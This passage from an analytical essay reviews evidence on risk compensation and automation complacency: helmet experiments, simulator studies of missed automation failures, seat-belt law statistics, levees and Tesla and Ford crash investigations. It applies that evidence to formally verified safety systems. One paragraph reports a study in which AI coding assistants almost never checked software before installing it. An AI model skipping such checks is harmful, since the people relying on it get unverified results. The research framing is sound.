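Bolder is not always worse, though. A player who always stops after $n$ presses keeps the money with probability $1 - n/128$, so the average winnings per balloon are

$$n\left(1 - \frac{n}{128}\right)$$

This is the same formula as the textbook driver's, with $n/128$ as the risk, and it is largest at 64 presses, where the risk is one half. Both groups stopped too early. Stopping at 40.4 presses wins about 27.6 units per balloon on average and stopping at 31.1 wins about 23.5, so a typical helmet wearer chose a better stopping point than a typical cap wearer. The experiment is evidence that helmet wearers took more risk, but not that they took too much.

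It may not even be good evidence of that. In *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, a 2018 comment, Radun and Lajunen pointed out that the experimenters knew the real purpose of the study. They fitted the headgear themselves and pretended to calibrate it, so they could have unintentionally conveyed what they expected. Gamble and Walker also hadn't reported where they recruited their participants. If these were students who had heard about the laboratory's well-publicised helmet research, some may have guessed what the helmet was for. Radun and Lajunen also found it odd that the helmet seemed to affect scores on the questionnaire more than scores on the game, since the questionnaire is supposed to measure a lasting personality trait. They didn't claim that any of this had produced the result, only that the design could not rule it out.

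The study was also small, with about 40 people in each group, so a difference between groups had to reach roughly 0.45 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in seven, and the measured effect would then be more than twice the real one. Experiments in which a subtle cue changes behaviour without people realising have also replicated poorly. Researchers repeated two experiments in which reminders of God had seemed to encourage risk-taking, this time with 1,104 people, and did not find the effect.

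Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019) came nearest to a replication in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*. They tested 40 people, half of them in helmets, with a different game. In each round the player chose between a gamble that paid either 11 cents or nothing and a milder one with the same average payout, such as 6 cents or 5. Helmet wearers did not choose the risky gamble more often overall, and the two groups had the same appetite for thrills. However, when the alternative was the mildest gamble, helmet wearers took the risky one 49 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for people without helmets. Schmidt and colleagues interpret this as indifference to risk, because the helmet wearers chose the risky gamble about half the time whatever the alternative was.

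They also recorded brain activity, and found that a rhythm associated with cognitive control was weaker in the helmet group. But the strength of that rhythm did not correlate with how often a person took the risky gamble, as it should have if it explained the choices. The people without helmets had no comparable headgear, because their eye tracker stood on the table, so the weight or discomfort of a helmet could explain some of the difference. With groups of 20, the study had less than an even chance of detecting an overall effect as large as the one Gamble and Walker reported, so failing to find it is only weak evidence against their result.

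A broader review gives little support to risk compensation by cyclists. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) collected 23 studies, of which 18 did not support the idea, three were mixed and two supported it. Both supporting studies came from Walker's laboratory. Radun is the critic who co-wrote the comment, so the review is not from a neutral party. Sixteen of the 23 studies used surveys or crash data, which make it hard to separate the effect of wearing a helmet from the traits of people who choose to wear one.

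Only three of the studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In one, from Norway, people used to helmets rode more slowly without one, but people not used to them rode no faster with one. Esmaeilikia and colleagues count this against risk compensation, which they define as getting bolder on *gaining* protection. That definition seems too strict, because a habitual wearer who rides faster with a helmet than without one is still taking more risk when protected. But unease at riding without familiar equipment could produce the same pattern.

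If the reaction depends on habit, an hour-long experiment would miss it, and so would one that shows people a safety proof for the first time.

None of this rules out spillover from a proof, but the helmet experiments are too weak to support an argument that it happens.

### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

The evidence on complacency is much firmer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator: keeping a target centred with a joystick, moving fuel between tanks, and supervising a computer that monitored four gauges for faults. The computer corrected most faults. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the fault on the gauge and press a key.

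Sixteen faults occurred in every ten minutes. For some participants the computer always caught 14 of them, for some it always caught 9, and for others it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that it was their job to catch whatever it missed.

In the first ten minutes the two groups did about equally well. In every later period, the group whose computer performed steadily caught significantly fewer of the faults the computer missed. The group whose computer's performance changed was soon catching more than 80 per cent. For the last 20 minutes the computer stopped dealing with faults, and the steady-performance group improved but never caught up.

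*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. After about 20 minutes, steady automation again made people much worse at noticing failures. But when watching the gauges was their only job, they caught failures very efficiently, and the steadiness of the computer's performance made no difference.

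That last result suggests one reason why steady good performance lowers checking. Every look at the gauges takes attention away from the joystick and the fuel. If $p$ is the chance that the computer has missed something, $L$ is the loss from leaving it uncorrected and $c$ is the cost of looking, then looking is worthwhile only when

$$pL > c$$

A reliable machine makes $p$ small, so a sensible person with other work to do looks less often. Frequent looking is still worthwhile for someone with no other work, because $c$ is then close to zero.

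This can't be the whole explanation, because people paid no more attention to a computer that always missed seven faults than to one that always missed two. The groups were small, though, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that steadiness would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an early judgement of a device and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving in the same way. If a computer's performance varies, people have reason to keep reassessing it.

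People who check a machine less can also miss the evidence that they should check it more. In the simulator, a fault that nobody noticed cleared itself after ten seconds. To a person who caught only half of the computer's failures, the computer seemed to fail half as often as it did, which was a reason to check even less.

All these mechanisms should apply to a verified controller. It may be steadier inside its operating domain than any machine in these experiments, and its overseers usually have other tasks. Like the green light, the certificate gives no sign if an assumption fails.

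### When the aid is silent or wrong

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Skitka distinguished two mistakes that people make with automatic aids. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. A commission error is following the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite contradictory information. Someone who relies on a proof could make either mistake. A driver might overlook a hazard that the verified system was not designed to detect, or might keep to the proved 55.1 m on a visibly wet road.

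In the first experiment, which Skitka published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always accurate.

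Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aid announced events correctly 94 per cent of the time. The students put the figure at 81 per cent on average, yet they still failed to check the aid. Their complacency did not depend on false assurance, so correcting what people believe about a system's reliability may do little to reduce it. Errors were more common among students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility.

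Even so, the aid helped overall. Skitka's averages can be broken down as follows, with the figure for wrong instructions in the unaided group obtained by subtraction:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without aid | Correct with aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
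| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

If students had kept reading their gauges as before, the aid would have added 11.2 correct responses. It added 5.0, so about 55 per cent of the potential gain was lost.

This calculation treats all events as equally important. The aid would have done more harm than good if each of the 12 events it got wrong had mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as each of the others. With a safety proof, the cases outside the operating domain may well be the unusual and dangerous ones, so an average over all cases could make the proof look better than it is.

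Skitka's second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Some students learned in training that they *could* check the aid, and others that they *must*. A third group also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

Students who received the explanation of the errors followed, on average, 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those with ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce omission errors. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second person watching the same gauges had a detectable effect on either kind of error.

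Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's training reduced one kind of error but was far from preventing it. More recently, radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when an AI system gave them wrong recommendations.

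These results suggest that a line of small print is unlikely to be enough to deal with a proof's limits. "Check that the assumptions hold" is much like the instruction "Verify". But the students knew only that their aid would sometimes fail, and had no way to tell when. If a proof's limits are stated, people could focus their attention on the cases it doesn't cover, provided they can recognise those cases when they arise.

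### AI advice and the word "verified"

Unlike a warning light, advice from a language model can look like the work of a competent colleague. Perry and colleagues reported in 2022 that programmers with an early AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. This is a clear case of false assurance, though the finding is now mainly of historical interest because coding assistants have improved greatly since then.

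Formal verification may not protect people from this, even though a proof checker rejects a faulty proof however persuasive it looks. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) examined students who used ChatGPT while proving programs correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. ChatGPT helped them complete tasks, but their trust in it did not always match how well they did. Some remained sceptical of correct code because they did not fully understand it. One student was tired, got code quickly and "strongly trusted" it. Another felt uncomfortable with Dafny and so had no choice but to trust ChatGPT. These are individual remarks, but the last student's situation will be common with safety proofs, because the people who most need to rely on a proof are often the least able to examine it.

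*LeanSide* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction. It describes a system that translates a student's written proof into formal steps, verifies them, and restates each step in ordinary language. When the system marked a whole proof as verified, students who had doubted the proof did not immediately become more confident in it. Their confidence rose substantially after they had gone through the steps and were satisfied that each one matched what they had meant.

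The students checked whether the formal statement matched the intended one, which no proof checker can do for them, and people ought to treat verified results this way. But some students relied on the mark itself, including one who felt "extremely confident" in a result because it was verified. The students had also written the proofs themselves, so they knew what each step was supposed to say, an advantage that a buyer or regulator lacks.

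People outside mathematics may respond to the term "formally verified" without knowing what it means. *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (2025) found that users viewed formal verification favourably although they generally knew little about it. The term could easily give them false assurance, because people who don't know what verification is can't know what it leaves out. The study proposes a label showing which parts of a product have been verified and how far.

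Trust ratings may be a poor guide to what people do. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) investigated whether formal verification and certification lead people to follow investment advice from AI. The question in its subtitle is whether formal verification is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". If people act on a proof without reporting more trust, a trust questionnaire would miss the effect. Skitka's students similarly rated their aid poorly but followed it anyway.

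AI systems increasingly decide whether to rely on a certificate. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether signals of trustworthiness changed how often AI coding assistants verified software. The assistants took a step to verify it in 8 of 1,344 trials with a signal and in none of 384 without one. They checked so little without a signal that adding one could hardly have made them check less, so the experiment can't show whether certificates make AI assistants complacent. It does suggest that stating a proof's limits won't protect anyone if the only reader is an assistant that doesn't look at them.

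### From the laboratory to an organisation

Because Skitka assigned the aid at random, it is reasonable to conclude that the aid caused the extra missed events. The direction of the effect is also well supported, since several experiments found that people check a machine less when it usually does the job for them. The size of the effect in an organisation is less certain.

The 55 per cent offset, for example, depends on Skitka's decision to make the aid fail on 12 events out of 100. If the aid had failed on only one event in 100 and students had behaved the same way on each kind of event, the offset would have been about 4 per cent. People would probably check even less if failures were that rare, which would raise the offset, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

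Skitka's students were earning course credit and had nothing to lose if their aircraft crashed. Professionals might be more careful, because a mistake could end their career, or less careful after years without a failure. Drivers' use of partial automation on real roads shows the effects of long exposure better than a laboratory session does.

A more basic difference is that the students could always look at their gauges, whereas a company that believes its system is proved safe can cut back its monitoring, for instance by moving its testers to another project. The experiments described here measured how closely people watched, but didn't let anyone decide how much monitoring to provide.

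An experiment could test how a safety proof affects the way engineers divide a testing budget. Researchers could give engineers the same system with no proof, with a proof described only as showing that the system is "safe", or with a proof and a full list of its limits. Each engineer would then divide a fixed budget between the parts that the proof covers and the parts that it doesn't. A good result would be for the engineers with the full list to move money towards the uncovered parts. To reliably detect a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 400 engineers in each group, or 1,200 in total. That many engineers would be hard to recruit, whereas governments and insurers already have records of how millions of drivers fared before and after a new safety measure.

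## Field statistics: do safety measures change behaviour?

Governments have required safety equipment in cars for more than half a century, and they also count road deaths. Economists have argued since 1975 about how much of a safety measure's benefit people offset by taking more risks. These records haven't settled the argument, mainly because nobody can observe how many people would have died under different rules.

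### Peltzman and his critics

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman's model of the driver predicts that people will give up some of this protection by driving faster. He fitted equations to past trends in road deaths and used them to predict deaths without the rules. His most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". In his account, extra deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists offset close to 100 per cent of the lives saved inside cars.

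This conclusion depends on how accurate the predictions are. An equation can fit the country's single history well and still predict poorly what comes next. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations and found them unstable. Some variables looked arbitrary, some were correlated with one another, and important factors were missing. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, also rejected the result.

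Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the engineering benefit seemed to "swamp" it. Unlike his 1985 paper, Garbacz's studies of seat-belt use in the early 1990s found offsets in both New Zealand and the United States.

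### Seat-belt laws as a better test

Laws that make people *wear* seat belts are easier to study because they start on a known date. Britain's began on 31 January 1983. According to a review by the Flemish road-safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), the statisticians Harvey and Durbin found 23 per cent fewer casualties among car drivers afterwards, but 7.8 per cent more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent more among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause. The comparison covers only one country and one starting date, so anything else that raised cyclist deaths in 1983 would look like an effect of the law.

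American states passed seat belt laws at different times from December 1984 onwards, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. Cohen and Einav did this for 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), using records of how many people actually wore belts. They looked separately at people outside the car because a belt can't protect a pedestrian. If belt-wearing leads to more pedestrian deaths, it must be by changing how people drive.

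They made the comparison in three ways. The table shows their estimates, converted to the change in deaths per billion vehicle miles if belt use rose from 0% to 100%.

| What they compared | Car occupants | People outside the car |
|---|---|---|
| States with high and low belt use | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Each state with itself, as belt use changed | −2.7 | −0.1 |
| Each state with itself, using only changes in belt use due to the laws | −5.2 | +0.7 |

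People wear seat belts more where the roads are dangerous, which is why the first row seems to show that belts increase deaths among the people who wear them. The same distortion creates apparent evidence of risk compensation in the right-hand column, and Cohen and Einav think it explains Garbacz's later results.

Comparing each state with itself removes lasting differences between states, such as weather. But a state might also promote seat belts because deaths have been rising, which would make belts look less effective than they are. The last row avoids this problem by using only the changes in belt use that the laws brought about, because the timing of these laws depended mostly on politics, such as whether the governor wanted to spend that session on gun control.

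Cohen and Einav reported no significant evidence of compensation. That is a fair summary, but their final estimate of +0.7 has a standard error of 0.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of about 2.1. At the top of that range, extra deaths outside the car would cancel 40 per cent of the lives saved inside it. The result is strong evidence against a full offset but rather weak evidence against a moderate one.

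### Thirty-seven years of data

Anderson, Liang and Sabia reproduced these results in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022) and extended the data to 2019. In the added years, 21 states moved from a secondary to a primary seatbelt law. A secondary law lets police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, while a primary law lets them stop the car just because the driver is unbelted.

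Since 2003, statisticians had noticed a problem with the usual method for studying laws that states adopt at different times. The method partly uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones, which biases the estimate if the law's effect grows with time. Anderson and colleagues therefore also compared adopters only with states that never passed that kind of law.

Primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. Before the laws, death rates followed the same path in both groups of states. They dropped by about 5 per cent in the year a law took effect and were down by more than 8 per cent after four years. Secondary laws had a smaller effect, and the estimates depended on the method. None of the main models showed a clear change in deaths among people outside the car.

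Some of the alternative models did show a rise, however:

| Alternative model | Type of law | Rise in deaths outside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage changes, 1983–1997 | Primary from the start | about 10% |
| Percentage changes to 2019, compared with never-adopters | Secondary | about 5% |
| States weighted by population, 1983–1997 | Upgrade to primary | about 14% |
| States weighted by population to 2019, compared with never-adopters | Upgrade to primary | about 9% |
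| States weighted by population to 2019, compared with never-adopters | Secondary | about 8% |

Three of these five (the first, second and last) are significant only at the 10 per cent level. Anderson and colleagues tested three kinds of law in about a dozen models, so chance alone would probably have produced a few significant rises. But chance should have produced about as many significant falls, and the same tables contain none. A small rise in deaths outside the car seems quite possible.

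Cohen and Einav had already found the first of these results. In their data, primary laws were associated with a 9 per cent rise in deaths outside the car, which they called a "puzzle". They doubted that it was risk compensation, because deaths outside the car didn't rise with belt use itself. This is a sensible check, but they lacked belt-use records for many states in the years before 1990, when most of the laws came in.

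Even if the 9 per cent rise in deaths outside the car was real, primary laws would still be clearly worthwhile. About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died each year in this period. The same model estimates that primary laws cut occupant deaths by 5.9 per cent, which would save about 2,070 lives a year if every state had one. The 9 per cent rise would mean about 440 additional deaths a year, offsetting about a fifth of the lives saved.

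Seat belts do so well in the field statistics partly because they protect most of the people at risk. A narrow proof might not cover most of the risk. For the hypothetical proof that covered a tenth of total risk, a 9 per cent rise in the remaining risk would cancel nearly all of the gain.

### The shortfall inside the car

Deaths outside the car are only part of the offset, since drivers who take more risks also endanger themselves. Laboratory evidence suggests that a belt prevents 40 to 50 per cent of deaths among front-seat occupants in crashes. Cohen and Einav's figure of −5.2 is roughly a quarter of the death rate expected if nobody wore a belt. Real-world belt use therefore seems to save about half as many lives as the laboratory figure implies.

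Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, blame such gaps on research that looks only at crashes. The probability of dying on the road is

$$P(\text{death}) = P(\text{crash}) \times P(\text{death} \mid \text{crash})$$

Crash tests and police reports provide evidence only about the second factor, the risk of death in a crash. If belts cut that risk by 45 per cent but belted drivers crashed 30 per cent more often, the overall risk of death would be 1.3 × 0.55 = 0.715 of what it was, a reduction of about 28 per cent. A researcher with a complete set of police reports would still find a 45 per cent reduction, because the reports cover only crashes.

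The logic is right, and it applies to proofs too, because testing a verified component inside its operating domain can't reveal how often people now use it outside that domain. But Maheshri and Winston overstate the gap they report between reductions of 40 to 60 per cent in crash-based studies and about 10 per cent in state-level ones, though they acknowledge that the studies measure different things. Cohen and Einav's main result, for instance, is that a 1 per cent increase in belt use lowers occupant deaths by 0.13 per cent, which is not the same as a 13 per cent lower risk for each person who wears a belt.

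Some of the remaining gap is not due to compensation, because careful drivers are more likely to obey a belt law and had less to gain from it. The missing half is therefore better read as an upper limit on the offset among car occupants than as an estimate.

Some people drive faster when they wear a seat belt. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid describes a go-kart experiment in which people who drove first without a belt and then with one went significantly faster the second time. On a Dutch motorway, drivers who didn't normally wear a belt drove faster when the experimenter, Janssen, made them wear one. In a follow-up, new wearers still drove faster and also followed other cars more closely. This suggests that compensation can continue after the protection stops being new, at least in people who initially didn't want it.

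### Airbags, brakes and warning systems

Antilock brakes, which stop the wheels locking when a driver brakes hard, provide the best field evidence of risk compensation. A Munich taxi company fitted them to part of its fleet of otherwise identical cars. The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not significant. Their drivers went faster, took bends more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately. In Oslo, taxis with antilock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 90 km/h, that difference is 15 metres. A driver who closes up to a proved safe distance behaves in much the same way.

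A safety measure can lose some of its benefit even if nobody drives differently. Evans, who devised the feedback parameter, and his colleague Gerrish studied two-vehicle crashes in five American states. On wet roads, antilock brakes made a car 32 per cent less likely to hit the vehicle ahead but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. The rear impacts probably increased because the car could stop faster than the vehicle following it.

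Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Some of them switched to cars with airbags or antilock brakes. Unlike the studies of whole states, this one could allow for the kind of person who buys a safer car. These buyers turned out to be more safety-conscious than average. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker journeys.

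The study by Winston and colleagues was too small to show whether drivers offset the benefit of airbags. Only 16 of the accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. The central estimate is that airbags reduced the probability of such an accident by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. Winston and colleagues call this "considerable" offsetting because they compare it with an official prediction of up to 40 per cent. But they also report that government engineers expected early airbags to reduce injuries by 20 per cent, and by that standard there was no offset. They concede in a footnote that they cannot rule out a partial or even a complete offset.

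In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) matched every speeding ticket that Israeli police issued in 2018 to the 2.6 million private cars on the road. They studied three systems that warn drivers about drifting out of a lane, getting too close to the car ahead, and nearby pedestrians. Car models with these systems received about 11 to 14 per cent more speeding tickets, after allowing for the number of cars, distance travelled and type of car. But when the researchers took parking tickets into account, they found the association only among models whose drivers also collected parking tickets. They suggest that the systems embolden people who already tend to break rules.

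That may be true, but each observation in the study is a car model, and a model like the Mazda 3 has thousands of drivers, so the ones who get parking tickets may not be the ones who speed. Warning systems are also more common in newer cars, and the analysis doesn't control for the car's age, so the result may only reflect faster driving by people who buy new cars. Still, the possibility that a minority does most of the compensating matters, because an average over all drivers would hide it. If the same is true of companies, a survey of typical AI developers could be reassuring even while the few that matter most cut their monitoring.

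### Face coverings

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people worried that masks would make people careless about distancing and handwashing. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers on the question and found no consistent evidence either way.

Laboratory and field experiments gave different results on physical distance. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people chose to stand closer to somebody in a mask. In five of six field experiments, people kept the same distance or stayed further away. Most laboratory participants moved a slider on a screen or met characters in virtual reality, so they had no chance of catching anything. In most of the field experiments, participants didn't know they were in a study. One laboratory experiment also measured how far apart people normally stood. Participants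 kept about that distance from a person in a mask and stood further from a person without one, so the difference came from extra caution around bare faces.

This is a warning against relying too much on laboratory results, including those on helmets, though the error could go in either direction.

Ten natural experiments compared how much people went out in places or periods with different mask rules. Five found that people went out more when masks were compulsory, four found no change and one found that they went out less. If the five are right, people could have had more chances to be infected even if they kept their distance perfectly, just as a safety guarantee for motorways could lead to more journeys on ordinary streets.

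### Levees

A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off low-lying land, resembles a domain-restricted proof more closely than a seat belt does. Engineers design it to hold back floods up to a stated size, often one that has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year. That limit is its operating domain. The estimate of how often large floods occur is part of its world model, and the soil under the embankment is part of its trusted base. A sound levee gives complete protection against floods within its limit but may give almost none against larger ones.

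Geographers use the term *levee effect* for what can happen after a levee is built. The land stays dry for years, people build on it, and a flood that exceeds the levee's design then destroys far more. An invented example shows how much building would cancel the levee's benefit. Suppose 100 houses stand on a flood plain. Each year there is a 4 per cent chance of a moderate flood, which causes one unit of damage per house, and a 1 per cent chance of a severe one, which causes three. A levee stops only the moderate floods.

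| | Expected damage per year | Damage in a severe flood |
|---|---|---|
| 100 houses, no levee | 7 | 300 |
| 100 houses, levee | 3 | 300 |
| 233 houses, levee | 7 | 699 |

Once there are 2.33 times as many houses, the average yearly loss is the same as it was before the levee. The losses now come from rare disasters more than twice as large as before. The levee has also stopped the moderate floods that used to remind people of the danger.

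People who move behind a levee may be reasonably accepting a risk they understand, because land beside a river is often valuable. But the rules can obscure the limit of the levee's protection. In the United States, buyers with federally backed mortgages generally have to insure buildings in mapped high-risk flood zones, but not behind a levee that the government has accredited against the flood level with a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year. A buyer could easily conclude that the land is safe, yet the chance of at least one flood above that level over a 30-year mortgage is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26 per cent.

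The levee effect is hard to measure for the same reason as the effect of seat belts. Growing towns have more to protect and are more likely to ask for a levee, so they would have more new houses behind it even if the levee attracted nobody. To separate the levee's effect from existing growth, a researcher would have to compare building on newly protected land with building on similar unprotected land, before and after the levee went up. Even a small effect could matter, because the extra houses would all be within reach of the next severe flood.

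### When people compensate

In a lecture to a world conference on injury prevention, published in 2000, Hedlund reviewed the evidence on risk compensation and set out four conditions that make it more likely:

1. People notice the safety measure.
2. It affects them.
3. They have a motive to change their behaviour.
4. They are free to change it.

These conditions partly explain the conflicting results. A taxi driver feels antilock brakes working, gains from finishing a trip sooner, and has nobody in the car checking the distance to the vehicle ahead. An ordinary driver also notices a seat belt, but soon gets used to it, and traffic often prevents them from going much faster. The steel beams inside car doors fail the first condition because drivers don't notice them.

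Hedlund wrote about measures such as seat belts and hard hats, so applying the conditions to a company that holds a safety proof is an inference without direct evidence. The company will certainly notice the proof, since it probably paid a great deal for it. The proof affects the company if it changes what customers will buy, what insurers charge, or how much testing seems necessary. The company's motive to take more risk could be much stronger than a driver's, because monitoring costs money every month and a competitor may be about to release a better system. Managers are also usually free to move engineers from testing to product development without asking anyone outside the company.

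On all four counts, such a company resembles the Munich taxi driver more than the average motorist in a seat belt, so the small offsets in the seat-belt studies are not very reassuring. However, a company employs people whose job is to know what the proof does not cover, and it may be sued if it ignores them. These people can prevent a spillover only if managers listen, which varies by company.

The fourth condition is the easiest for outsiders to change. A customer's contract could require the company to keep the same number of people monitoring the system until evidence from outside the operating domain shows that fewer are enough. The company would still have the same motive to cut back, but the contract would forbid it.

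## Crash investigations: automation used outside its operating domain

Millions of drivers already use partial driving automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, which has a limited operating domain. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over when it fails. Crashes involving these two systems show what can happen when a manufacturer states a system's limits but leaves it to drivers to respect them. Neither system came with a formal proof, so the crashes can't show how people respond to one.

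### Who enforces the limits

A car can be kept inside its operating domain by its software, by the owner's manual, or by the driver's own judgement. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E combined them:

| Limit of hands-free BlueCruise | What keeps the driver inside it |
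|---|---|
| Works only on certain mapped motorways | The software |
| Works only up to 80 mph | The software, which switches to a hands-on mode above that speed |
| Needs a driver who watches the road | The manual, and a camera that triggers a warning after 5 seconds of looking away |
| Cruise control won't slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph | Nothing, and the manual doesn't mention it |

The hands-on mode has no restrictions on the type of road and works up to 113 mph.

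Ford chose the 65 mph cut-off because sensors can mistake distant signs and bridges for stopped vehicles, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. The car has a separate emergency braking system, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect such systems to react to a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. The software therefore allowed hands-free driving between 65 and 80 mph in conditions where only the driver could be relied on to notice a stopped car.

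Two such crashes, both involving Mach-Es in hands-free mode, killed three people in early 2024. In San Antonio, one hit a stationary Honda at about 74 mph. In Philadelphia, another hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. In both cases, the driver ahead had swerved around the stopped cars moments earlier.

The camera did not keep either driver attentive. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road for 0.4 seconds or less after each look. Every glance at the road restarted the five-second count, so the system classed him as attentive. The Philadelphia driver was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, which the camera couldn't distinguish from watching the road. Even a perfect eye-tracker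 would miss some inattention, because a driver can face the road and still be mentally "a million miles away", as the researcher Missy Cummings told Fortune (2024).

The NTSB blamed both crashes partly on overreliance on the automation. The evidence for this is stronger in San Antonio, because the Philadelphia driver was also drunk and speeding, and might have crashed in an ordinary car. Both cars were within the operating domain that the software enforced, but neither could be expected to stop by itself in those conditions. A new federal standard will narrow that gap by requiring most new cars, from September 2029, to have automatic emergency brakes that can avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least activate at up to 90 mph.

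### The NTSB's recommendation after the Tesla crashes

The first fatal crash involving driving automation that the NTSB investigated happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. According to the manual, automatic steering was for motorways and similar roads without junctions. This road had junctions, but the software did not stop the driver from using Autopilot there.

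In 2017 the NTSB recommended that six carmakers add safeguards to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five replied, but Tesla had not by early 2020. In 2019 another Tesla driver died in much the same way at Delray Beach, about ten seconds after switching on Autopilot on a road with junctions. Tesla told investigators that limits on the operating domain didn't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

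Software that blocked Autopilot on roads with junctions would probably have prevented its use in both crashes. But restricting where people use a system doesn't make them monitor it, so the same software would not have helped in Mountain View, California, where in 2018 a Tesla steered into a motorway barrier while its driver apparently played a game on a phone.

The NTSB can investigate and recommend, but it can't make rules. In its 2026 report, it still found no federal guidelines on how carmakers should implement partial automation, and it asked the Department of Transportation to write some, including maximum speeds based on what each system can do. It also closed three 2017 recommendations on crash data, classifying the response to them as unacceptable. Board member Thomas Chapman accused the road safety regulator of a "lack of leadership", Shepardson reported for Reuters.

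### Investigation EA22-002

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls, began investigating Autopilot after a series of Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to a fuller inquiry, EA22-002. By then, according to Fortune (2022), it had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, and evidence that drivers were using Autopilot where its capabilities were limited.

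By the time it closed the case in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, for reasons such as missing data or another driver being at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road in low-grip conditions, such as on wet surfaces | 145 |
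| The driver turned off the automatic steering without meaning to, and the car left the road | 111 |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. Most of the drivers had time to act. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examines 109 of these crashes and estimates that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. A car at 70 mph covers about 155 metres in five seconds. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

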